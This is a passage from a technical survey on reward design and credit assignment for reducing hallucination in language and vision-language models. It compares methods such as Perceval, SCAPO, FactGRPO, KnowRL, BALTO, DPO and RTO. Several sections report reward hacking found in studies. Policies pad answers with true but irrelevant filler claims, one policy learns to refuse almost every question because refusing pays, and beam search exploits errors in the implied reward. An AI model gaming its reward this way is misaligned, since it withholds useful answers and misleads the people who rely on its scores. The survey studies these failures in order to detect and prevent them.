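Separate advantages did better in every case, with the largest gap at seven photographs. Some of the smaller gaps for the 4B model are about as large as the variation between runs. These results are good evidence that finer credit helps when the scores stay the same. But BERTScore does not measure hallucination directly, and unrelated photographs are an ideal case for separate credit because nothing in one description should depend on another.

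In the second experiment, the policy answered four questions about a set of charts. When it wrote a short explanation before each answer, separate advantages raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points in all six comparisons. When it gave only the answers, the difference ranged from −1.7 to +1.9 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this contrast to segment length, because a wrongly assigned advantage affects more tokens when the segment includes an explanation. The individual differences are small for a test of only 272 questions, but the consistent gains with explanations fit this account.

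### Perceval: a small correction to the shared advantage

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a more cautious change to GRPO, using a model called Perceval. Perceval takes an image, a question and a response, and returns the exact phrases that contradict the image. Unlike DOPA, it can detect wrong positions and attributes, and it works on images without labels. Min, Zhou and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5-VL responses in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the errors.

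The policy's main reward is still for answering the question correctly. If a response has the advantage $A$, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in a flagged phrase and 0 elsewhere, token $t$ gets

$$A'_t = A - \alpha\, m_t\, |A|$$

The researchers set $\alpha = 0.1$, so a false phrase in a response with an advantage of +1 gets +0.9. Training still makes that phrase more likely, though by slightly less than the rest of the response. In a response with an advantage of −1, a false phrase gets −1.1, and the true phrases around it still get −1.

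This small correction raised accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images. Adding Perceval to GRPO increased the 3-billion-parameter policy's score from 80.1% to 83.2%, a gain of six questions, and the 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 84.3% to 86.4%, a gain of four. The smaller policy also improved on most tests of mathematics and charts, although training used Perceval only on perception questions.

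Strengthening the correction to $\alpha = 0.3$ reduced the smaller policy's accuracy on V* to 78.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues suspect that flagged phrases contain many harmless words, which a heavy penalty also suppresses. SCAPO penalises harmless words much more strongly, but its verified labels presumably give fewer false alarms.

The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was not learning to deceive Perceval. The same pattern could appear if the policy learned to exploit some of Perceval's mistakes and then stopped improving, so an independent check of the unflagged responses would be more convincing. The reward for correct answers limits the incentive to say less, since leaving out the relevant detail usually makes the answer wrong, but an open request to describe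 an image has no such safeguard.

Perceval can also help without further training. When it flags a claim, the system can cut the response just before the claim and let the policy continue from there. With up to 16 such attempts, the smaller policy reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 complete responses.

### The cost of local credit

SCAPO's reward for a subsentence doesn't depend on what follows it. Long and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a later hallucination can't reduce the reward for an earlier true statement. But some true statements make later errors more likely, and SCAPO doesn't lower their reward for this.

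Suppose the policy can begin with "A man sits on a bench" or "A man enjoys a picnic". Both mention a real man, so both earn +1, provided that "picnic" is not a listed object. After the first opening, each of the next two subsentences names a real object 90% of the time and earns 0.8 on average. After the second, the policy often mentions a basket or a blanket that is not in the image, so each subsentence is right 60% of the time and earns 0.2 on average. The expected totals are 2.6 and 1.4. Credit that includes later rewards would favour the first opening by 1.2, but SCAPO gives both openings the same credit.

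On-policy training limits this problem. Whenever the policy mentions a picnic and then adds a basket that isn't in the image, SCAPO penalises the basket, so the policy can learn to describe the scene without one. The problem is worse when the earlier text commits the policy to an error. After writing "Three animals lie at his feet", for example, the policy has to name three animals or contradict itself.

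Local credit also affects when a response stops. SCAPO's pseudocode assigns every token to a subsentence, so the token that ends the response presumably gets the last subsentence's reward. Stopping just after naming the tree would earn +1. Continuing with another object that is present 80% of the time would earn only 0.6 on average, even though it would increase the total. After a remark about the mood, continuing with that object would earn more than stopping, which earns −0.1. Many descriptions end with such a remark, which may be one reason SCAPO's policy did not learn to stop early.

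Rewarding individual objects, a finer unit than subsentences, didn't help. When Long and colleagues tried it, training became unstable, and hallucination rose along with coverage. They suggest that object-level rewards break up units of meaning.

Kim and colleagues tested a compromise on scientific figures, where the captions of the parts depend on one another. They averaged each segment's advantage with an advantage for the complete caption. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, scored by similarity to the published captions.

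| Advantage | Complete caption | Average over parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole caption only | 0.416 | 0.392 |
| Mean of the part scores, on every token | 0.403 | 0.392 |
| Each part separately | 0.412 | 0.404 |
| Separate and whole, averaged | 0.420 | 0.404 |

Separate credit again does better in the comparison between the second and third rows, when the part scores are the same. The mixture matched separate credit on the individual parts and did better on the complete caption. GPT-4o, which saw the captions but not the figures, also preferred the mixture to purely separate credit, by 11 percentage points for this model and 18 for a larger one.

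Kim and colleagues conclude that assigning credit to each segment separately discards useful information when segments depend on one another. But the mixture trained on both scores in the table, while each of the other methods trained on only one, so it was likely to do somewhat better anyway. Mixing separate advantages with the pooled mean of the same part scores would have tested their explanation more directly.

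## Claim-level rewards for factual long-form text

A long written answer can contain dozens of factual statements, and there is no image to check them against. Several systems therefore split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, and combine the verdicts into a single reward. Although these systems judge each claim separately, every part of the answer gets the same credit. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained five factuality methods on one model and reproduced almost none of the published gains. Newer experiments that assign the verdicts to the words in each claim have done better, but only under particular rules for dividing the credit.

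### From claims to a reward

In a typical pipeline, an extractor lists the claims in an answer, each small enough to check on its own. A retriever collects evidence for each claim, and a verifier, usually another language model, checks whether the evidence supports the claim. VeriScore, a widely used version from 2024, ignores unverifiable statements and compares each remaining claim with ten web search results.

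Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the policy list its own claims. It reasons about the question, writes the claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, and later turns the ones it is confident about into prose. For a list of $N$ claims, the reward is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the evidence supports claim $k$ and 0 otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the main setting, a correct claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6. A list that breaks the required format, strays from the question or contradicts the policy's own reasoning gets −1 instead.

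A cautious answer with three correct claims earns $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. A longer answer with eight correct claims and two false ones scores higher, at $8 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.6 = 2.0$. With seven correct and three false, it would earn only 1.0. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is more than 60% likely to be correct. At $\epsilon = 1$, a correct claim earns nothing, and Liu and Wang found that this setting made the policy conservative and reduced recall.

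If GRPO compares only the answers with rewards of 1.2 and 2.0, the two false claims in the longer answer become more likely. Liu and Wang apply the advantage only to claim tokens, not to the confidence values, but this does not separate true claims from false ones.

The reward also contributed little to their results. It was used in the last training stage for Llama 3.1 8B and raised the share of correct claims by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. The previous stage, which used DPO on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence values, had raised that share from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies.

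When Liu and Wang instead tried to teach confidence with a summed GRPO reward, the policy did not get better at ranking true claims above false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.602, compared with 0.605 before and 0.648 with DPO. They explain that sampled answers differ mostly in which claims they contain, which obscures differences in how well the confidence values fit. Pooling verdicts on facts creates the same kind of noise.

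### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues reran three methods for long answers and two that train mainly on short questions. FLAME ranks answers by their share of supported facts and trains with DPO. FactAlign applies KTO to whole answers and to individual sentences, which makes it the only one of the five that clearly assigns credit to parts of an answer. FactGRPO, which Liu and Wang used as their baseline, combines VeriScore verdicts into a reward for a variant of GRPO. KnowRL uses GRPO and FAITH uses PPO, both with rewards for correct short answers.

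The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as far as the released code and data allowed:

- **FLAME** scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Its claim that factuality training costs no helpfulness did not hold up, because its win rate against ordinary training was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%.
- **FactAlign**'s released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. A retrained version, without part of the original data mixture, ended 2.6 points below its own starting model.
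- **KnowRL**'s released model improved from 2.0% to 5.7% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, much as published. But this score leaves out refusals. The model refused 93% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.
- **FactGRPO** raised the share of supported claims in biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper. This run had only about a tenth of the published training.
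- **FAITH** gained 0.3 points from reinforcement learning, compared with 1.2 for the closest published version.

They then trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives results for 490 biographies and for TruthfulQA. The relevance-filtered score drops claims that don't answer the prompt, then combines precision with recall, counting 20 supported claims as full recall.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Relevance-filtered score | TruthfulQA accuracy |
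|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 32.5 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 32.4 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 32.6 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 29.1 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 34.2 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 3.6 | 17.0% |

FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in the filtered score is statistically significant, but not if full recall requires 23 supported claims instead of 20. FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because its biographies are about three words long. On a second set of long-form prompts, no method improved significantly on the untrained model.

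These results are good evidence that the published gains don't transfer easily, but weaker evidence that claim-level rewards can't work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, using small adapters instead of updating the whole network, and FactGRPO's short run is a serious limitation. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also used VeriScore as the reward for reinforcement learning. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3 14B, but fell slightly for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. The paper also used VeriScore to evaluate the models, without a filter for relevance, so part of the gain may come from filler.

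Luo and colleagues got better results by using the verdicts as training text. They trained the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable steps out of its answer. This raised Llama's score to 71.8.

### Filler, format and brevity

In the released configuration, FactGRPO's reward for a well-formed answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, is

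$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + 0.1\,w$$

where $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The first term doesn't depend on what the claims are about. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one policy replied that it had no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. That answer got 0.93 for factuality, which is what 13 supported claims out of 13 would earn. A real biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 would get 0.57, or 0.67 if the judge preferred it. In another answer, about a humorist called Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple and got 0.84.

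Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant statements *filler claims*. For each method that wrote long answers, they found filler claims in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, or roughly two fifths. The FactGRPO reward rises with the number of filler claims, so a policy can exploit it.

It is less clear that training taught the policy to do so. The relevance filter removes an average of 1.1 supported claims from each FactGRPO biography and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. On the other long-form prompts, it removes 4.4 from each FactGRPO response and 4.0 from each of the untrained model's. The policy's reward also barely rose during the shortened training, so there was little sign of exploitation of any kind, though a longer run might have led to more.

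Some of the other rewards have more obvious loopholes. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for refusing. An attempt that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $3p-1$, so refusing earns a higher reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In four runs that used the released settings or skipped the initial supervised stage, the policy ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. It rarely refused when trained with the settings and both stages described in the KnowRL paper.

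FAITH's reward model accepts an answer that forms part of the correct one, so an answer can leave words out without losing reward. But most of FAITH's brevity came from earlier supervised training on short answers, which had already cut biographies from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO's reward gives −1 to any answer without the expected reasoning tags, regardless of its facts. This formatting penalty is the only reason the reward ranked FactGRPO's own answers above those of the other methods.

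The verdicts are also noisy. In an audit of 300 claims, where two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to avoid true facts that are hard to find online. Extraction varies too, and two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

### Rubrics for what an answer should contain

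One way to discourage filler is to specify what a good answer should mention. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs a checklist of facts with a reward model for truthfulness. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such combinations using the same prompts and training settings.

Two language models wrote a list of required and optional points for each question, and a third merged the lists. An answer's coverage $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes. Once it has them all, optional points can add up to 0.2. The grounding score $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. The combined reward is

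$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,w$$

where $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the untrained model.

For a question with five required points and no optional ones, a fully supported answer that covers one point scores $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.16 \approx 0.56$. An answer that covers all five but includes an unsupported sentence scores $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, or 0.42 if the judge prefers it. The first answer still scores higher, but the gap is smaller than under a grounding-only reward, where the scores would be 1 and 0.

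The table gives results for Qwen3 4B and for an 8B Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. "Grounded" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "length" is the average number of factual sentences.

| Reward | Qwen grounded | Qwen coverage | Qwen length | Llama grounded | Llama coverage | Llama length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
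| Grounding only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| Grounding, detail, preference | 30.8 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 49.6 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| Grounding, rubric | 25.8 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 17.3 |
| Grounding, rubric, preference | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 |

Training with the grounding reward alone made both models say less, as similar rewards did for image descriptions. Training with the rubric reward alone made them say more. Wang and colleagues favour the three-part reward because it was the only one that improved grounding, scores on a separate checklist benchmark and creative writing for both models. However, the Llama model's factual answers were clearly better grounded when it was trained without the preference term, and they covered almost as much.

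The grounding figures exaggerate the trade-off because a single unsupported sentence disqualifies an answer, and longer answers have more chances to contain one. Before training, the Llama model's answers averaged 19.4 factual sentences, and 20.6% of the answers were fully grounded. If sentences were independent, each would have about a 92% chance of being supported. At that accuracy, about 50% of answers with 8.6 factual sentences would be fully grounded, close to the 51.2% that the grounding reward achieved. The same rough calculation suggests that sentences written under the rubric-only reward were no less accurate than the original ones. Errors are not independent in practice, but Wang and colleagues' training curves for Qwen also show that support for individual claims changed much less than the other two measures. The grounding reward alone probably made the Llama model's answers shorter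 without making their sentences much more accurate.

### Putting verdicts on the words

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) kept the verdicts separate and trained with PPO. As in Fine-Grained RLHF, the reward for each statement goes to its last token. Each sentence also gets a reward for informativeness. Llama 3.1 8B's average factuality score over three datasets rose from 0.639 to 0.686. The main comparison is with whole-answer training and methods that change how a model generates text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of placing the rewards separately.

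Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, provide a cleaner test for DPO. An annotation model labels each sentence in two sampled answers, and the answer with the larger share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one. Mask-DPO then drops false sentences in the preferred answer and true ones in the rejected answer from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y_w} \rho(s) \;-\! \sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y_l} \rho(s)\Big]\Big)$$

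Here $\rho(s)$ is the change in a sentence's log-probability relative to the reference model. On 177 test questions, 77.5% of sentences were correct with the mask and 68.4% without it. The masked version wrote more correct sentences (548 against 447) and fewer incorrect ones (161 against 206), so its higher accuracy did not come from writing fewer sentences.

That effect is much larger than the effect of RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected words, probably because independently sampled answers share little text that could cancel out. But the same model labelled the training data and judged these results. With FActScore, a separate evaluator, the mask raised the score only from 23.4% to 25.6%. On biographies, which the training prompts did not include, Mask-DPO scored 39.4%, compared with 30.3% for the original model, but its answers contained 28% fewer correct facts.

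For reinforcement learning, *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces FSPO, which starts with the advantage that GRPO assigns to the whole answer and reverses its sign for sentences whose verdict disagrees with it. A sentence that contradicts the evidence gets −1 in an answer with an advantage of +1, and a supported sentence gets +1 in an answer with −1. FSPO outperformed a version of GRPO that pooled the same factuality scores into one reward, but the tests were mathematics problems and a task of judging short answers.

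Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, compared pooled and separate credit on longer answers that a policy writes from supplied documents. In a pilot test on financial questions, only 2.8% of the tokens in an average answer were hallucinated. BALTO therefore penalises the smallest wrong part of a claim, such as the figure "11.4%" in a sentence about revenue. If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

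$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it is part of an error} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, so the advantages add up to zero. An answer without errors gets no update, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe claims.

The pooled alternative was GRPO with the share of correct claims as its reward, using the same verifier. Over three language models and up to three benchmarks, BALTO produced a higher percentage of fully supported answers in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 11 percentage points. The next table shows how much the results depend on the details, using Qwen3 8B on the financial questions. The last column is the percentage of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's.

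| Credit | Fully supported | As many claims |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.6 | – |
| Share of correct claims, on every token | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| BALTO, penalising the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
| BALTO, no credit for true claims | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| BALTO, fixed credit of +1 for true claims | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| BALTO, 20% of true tokens labelled false | 76.5 | 43.4 |

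Among the variants with separate credit, only the full version of BALTO beat the pooled reward on both measures. Penalising whole claims did worse than pooling, presumably because it also suppressed the correct words around each error. A fixed bonus for true claims encouraged the policy to make many claims, including false ones. FSPO also gives every supported claim a positive advantage, which may be why its results look similar.

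The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of credit granularity. The pooled reward doesn't use the exact position of the error within a claim, and GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, while BALTO does not. The verifier that supplied the rewards also measured the share of supported answers. In a human check of 90 examples, 81% of the claims it flagged were real errors. A separate judge preferred BALTO's answers overall in three of four comparisons with the pooled reward, but favoured the pooled policy 57.7% of the time for Qwen3 4B on the financial questions. Counting claims also doesn't measure their relevance, so filler would improve the last column as much as useful information would.

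## Training with a separate reward model or without one

The experiments so far don't settle whether it is better to train a separate reward model or to train the policy directly. FDPO reduced hallucination about as much as best-of-16 sampling with a reward model, and RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected words added little to ordinary DPO. CPO did worse than PPO in translation and DPO did worse than SCAPO in image description, but CPO and DPO also trained on fixed data, while PPO and SCAPO trained on new samples. In theory, DPO and reward-model training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, so which works better in practice depends on which of these conditions fail and how much that harms each method.

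### Why both methods can reach the same policy

If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward, and a developer has unlimited comparisons covering every possible response, a reward model can recover the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning can then find the best policy for that reward. DPO trains a policy so that its log-probabilities, relative to the reference model, fit the same choices, and under these conditions only the best policy fits them exactly. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach this policy if the reward network can represent the true reward, the policy network can represent the best policy, and training is exact.

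The methods can also agree when data is scarce. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider reward models whose score for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that some available policy gives its tokens. Each such reward model corresponds to exactly one policy. Fitting the reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, however few comparisons there are. (This version has no reference model. Adding one requires that the policy network can represent the solution.)

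Labeling newly sampled responses with the reward model adds no new information about what people prefer, because the model's scores come from the original comparisons.

### Deriving token rewards from DPO

DPO trains on preferences between whole responses, but the resulting policy also provides a score for every token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this score by treating each token as a separate step. Let $s$ be an unfinished text and $R_{\text{later}}$ the reward still to come, and define

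$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R_{\text{later}}/\beta) \mid s\big]$$

The average covers all the ways the reference model might continue the text, so $V^*$ is an expected future reward that gives extra weight to good continuations.

For the best policy, adding up the probabilities of all complete responses that continue with token $y_t$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

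The right side has the same form as $\delta_t$ in PPO, which adds the token's own reward to the change in value that follows. The left side requires only the two models' probabilities, so a developer can compute token scores from a DPO-trained policy without training anything else.

In the bench example, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose that the reference model writes a true sentence (+1) 80% of the time and a false one (−1) otherwise. Each remaining sentence contributes $\log(0.8e + 0.2e^{-1}) \approx 0.81$ to $V^*$. A true sentence therefore scores $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, and the false sentence about the dog scores $-1 - 0.81 = -1.81$. The log ratio of the two policies' probabilities gives the same score for a true sentence, since the best policy writes one 96.7% of the time and $\log(0.967/0.8) \approx 0.19$.

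These scores are the same if the reward is given as a single total at the end, because $V^*$ then changes by the same amounts along the way. With ideal training, preferences between whole responses are therefore enough to identify the mention of the dog as the error.

### Whether the blame is correct

Many ways of dividing a total reward among tokens fit the same preferences, including one that gives the invented dog a high score and the real tree a low one. In an exact DPO solution, the total rewards, the reference model and $\beta$ determine a single best policy and therefore a single set of token scores, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one at every token.

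Real preference data, however, covers a tiny share of possible responses, and many policies that fit it about equally well can give low scores to different words. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determines how close the learned scores come to the right ones.

Even exact scores, like those of a temporally coherent reward model, measure how much a part of the response changes the expected reward, not whether that part is true. If the policy has already written "Three animals lie at his feet" and there are none, naming the first animal may bring almost no further penalty, because $V^*$ has already fallen.

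The sign of a score is also a poor test of whether a token is right. Averaged over text by the reference model, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the example, the average is −0.21 per sentence, even though 80% of the sentences are true. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. The average score of those responses then tends to become negative too, which explains why DPO often makes preferred responses less likely.

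The direct evidence from Rafailov and colleagues consists of a few examples. In one, they took a correct summary of a Reddit post, which described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. A DPO-trained model's scores differed at the changed words but stayed similar elsewhere. Such errors are unusually blatant, so the ProcessBench results are more informative. There, DPO-derived token scores helped locate errors but were often wrong.

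Log-ratio rewards may be less useful when developers save memory by training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that such a policy stays so close to the reference model that the log-ratios are tiny at every token. Rescaling them into credit weights can then spread credit almost evenly or concentrate it on a few arbitrary tokens. Small log-ratios can still be largest at the right tokens, so developers would need to check whether this problem occurs.

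### Errors that the training data does not contain

Like FDPO, ordinary DPO gets no signal about errors that the policy starts to make only during training. A reward model trained on the same pairs can score text that contains these new errors, although those scores may be unreliable.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether new samples help in a well-matched experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They trained policies with ordinary DPO and holistic reward models on the same preferences, starting from the same model. For *online* DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and they ran DPO with unchanged settings on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest.

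Online DPO produced better summaries than ordinary DPO after the same number of updates, according to GPT-4o. It also improved policies already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human judgements. The reward model had evidently learned something from the preference data that the DPO policy had not. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more training examples.

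Both conditions in this experiment used DPO's loss, so it compares training on fixed data with training on new samples scored by a reward model, not DPO with PPO. Using a separate reward model is different from using reinforcement learning.

### When a network is too limited

Shi and colleagues also work out what happens when a network can't represent its ideal solution, still assuming unlimited data and exact training. In the table, "Reward model" means training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

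| | Adequate reward network | Limited reward network |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate policy network | Equal | DPO equal or better |
| Limited policy network | Reward model equal or better | Either can win |

If the policy network cannot represent every policy, reinforcement learning and DPO can favour different policies, because the first maximises penalised reward and the second fits the preference data. If the reward network cannot represent the true reward, reinforcement learning optimises the policy for the wrong target. DPO avoids the intermediate step of fitting a separate reward model by training the policy directly on the preferences.

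The researchers reproduced these patterns with GPT-2 large by freezing half of the policy's layers or training only a small part of the reward model. These runs compared reinforcement learning with online DPO, and the "adequate" reward model was the same network that defined the true reward. The results confirm that the effects can occur but do not measure how large they are in ordinary training.

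The policy usually has to learn a harder function than a holistic reward model, which only has to predict the final score. The policy's log-ratios must also reflect $V^*$, which depends on everything the reference model might write next.

This can make DPO need more data. In a simplified task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues assume that only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. For 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, so the reward model would need roughly a third as much data as DPO, ignoring constants.

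That reward model requires an estimator that is hard to compute. The error bound for a practical alternative shrinks only with the square root of $n$. It is weaker than DPO's bound at the large sample sizes for which the researchers prove DPO's limit. The experiments better support the practical claim. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models became more accurate than DPO-trained models as the datasets got smaller.

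*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives another advantage for reward models. If the assumed preference model is wrong by a small amount $\gamma$, DPO's loss is at least proportional to $\gamma$, while the loss from reward-model training with a large enough network is at most proportional to $\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.08$, these bounds are 0.08 and about 0.006, ignoring constant factors. According to the paper, this doesn't make reward-model training better in general, since other errors can outweigh the difference when $\gamma$ is small.

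### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues think that online training works better because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, a few examples can teach a network to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding such a path requires the right choice at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can learn to judge well from preferences too few to teach good writing directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward.

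Their results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well at best-of-n selection as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better. Holistic reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. Adding DPO's reference model reduced accuracy further.

The token scores in that comparison had to be the log-probabilities of a policy, so the result isn't evidence against part-level reward models in general. TLDR, which can give any token any score, judged whole responses slightly better than its holistic counterpart.

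Earlier studies disagree on whether DPO or PPO works better, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the reward model. They cite studies in which PPO with a good or perfect reward beat DPO. DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, but the reward model there started from GPT-2 large and was trained for only three epochs. Checking whether a photograph contains a dog is probably easier than writing a full and accurate description of it, which favours using a separate reward model to reduce hallucination if the model's checks are reliable.

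### Cost, reuse and exploitation

The table compares the practical properties of the two approaches.

| | Separate reward model | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks used in training | Policy, reference and reward model, plus a value model for PPO | Policy and, usually, a reference model |
| New responses | The reward model scores them | Someone or something else has to label them |
| Other policies | Developers can reuse the scorer | Each policy needs its own training run |
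| Checking for mistakes | Developers can test the scorer on labelled errors before training | Developers mostly have to test the finished policy |
| Use after training | Selecting, guiding or flagging responses | None needed, and no added cost per response |
| Typical failure | The policy exploits the scorer's mistakes | The policy overfits the fixed pairs |

A scorer can be much less accurate on another model's text, as TokenHD was, so a developer who reuses a scorer with a new policy may still need new labels.

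Training without a separate reward model doesn't rule out reward hacking either. Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries from a DPO-trained model using beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable ones. By the token equation, this amounts to searching for a high reward. Five beams raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. More beams produced much longer and worse summaries, possibly because the search had begun to exploit errors in the implied reward.

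Training for too long can also hurt performance without any search. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B until the loss stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 41.7% at its best settings to 30.7%, about the same as before training. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, fell from 39.8% to 4.6%. Direct methods have fewer parts to tune, but their results can depend heavily on when training stops.

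This experiment also used an existing reward model to choose its training pairs. The policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Much direct optimisation avoids reinforcement learning but still relies on a separate scorer for its data.

### RTO: giving DPO's token scores to PPO

Reinforced token optimisation (RTO) combines the two approaches. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train a model $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ with DPO. They then return to the original supervised model and train it with PPO, using the reward

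$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}(t=T)\,R(x,y)$$

The first term is the DPO-derived token reward, and the second is the usual drift penalty. $R$ is the score a small reward model gives the whole response, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

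If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$ and there were no $R$, the first two terms would combine into $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi)$. $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ itself maximises the expected sum of this reward, so PPO would use a lot of compute only to reproduce the DPO model. Any improvement in the goal of training must come from $R$ or from different values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length and the Arena-Hard figures for style.

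| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| PPO with a holistic reward | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to sentence ends | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO, total reward reduced to $R$ | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Moving the token rewards to the last token changes neither a response's total reward nor the best policy, but it lowered the win rates by six and seven points. The drop is clear evidence that the placement of a reward can matter in practice. Most of the hallucination experiments lack this control.

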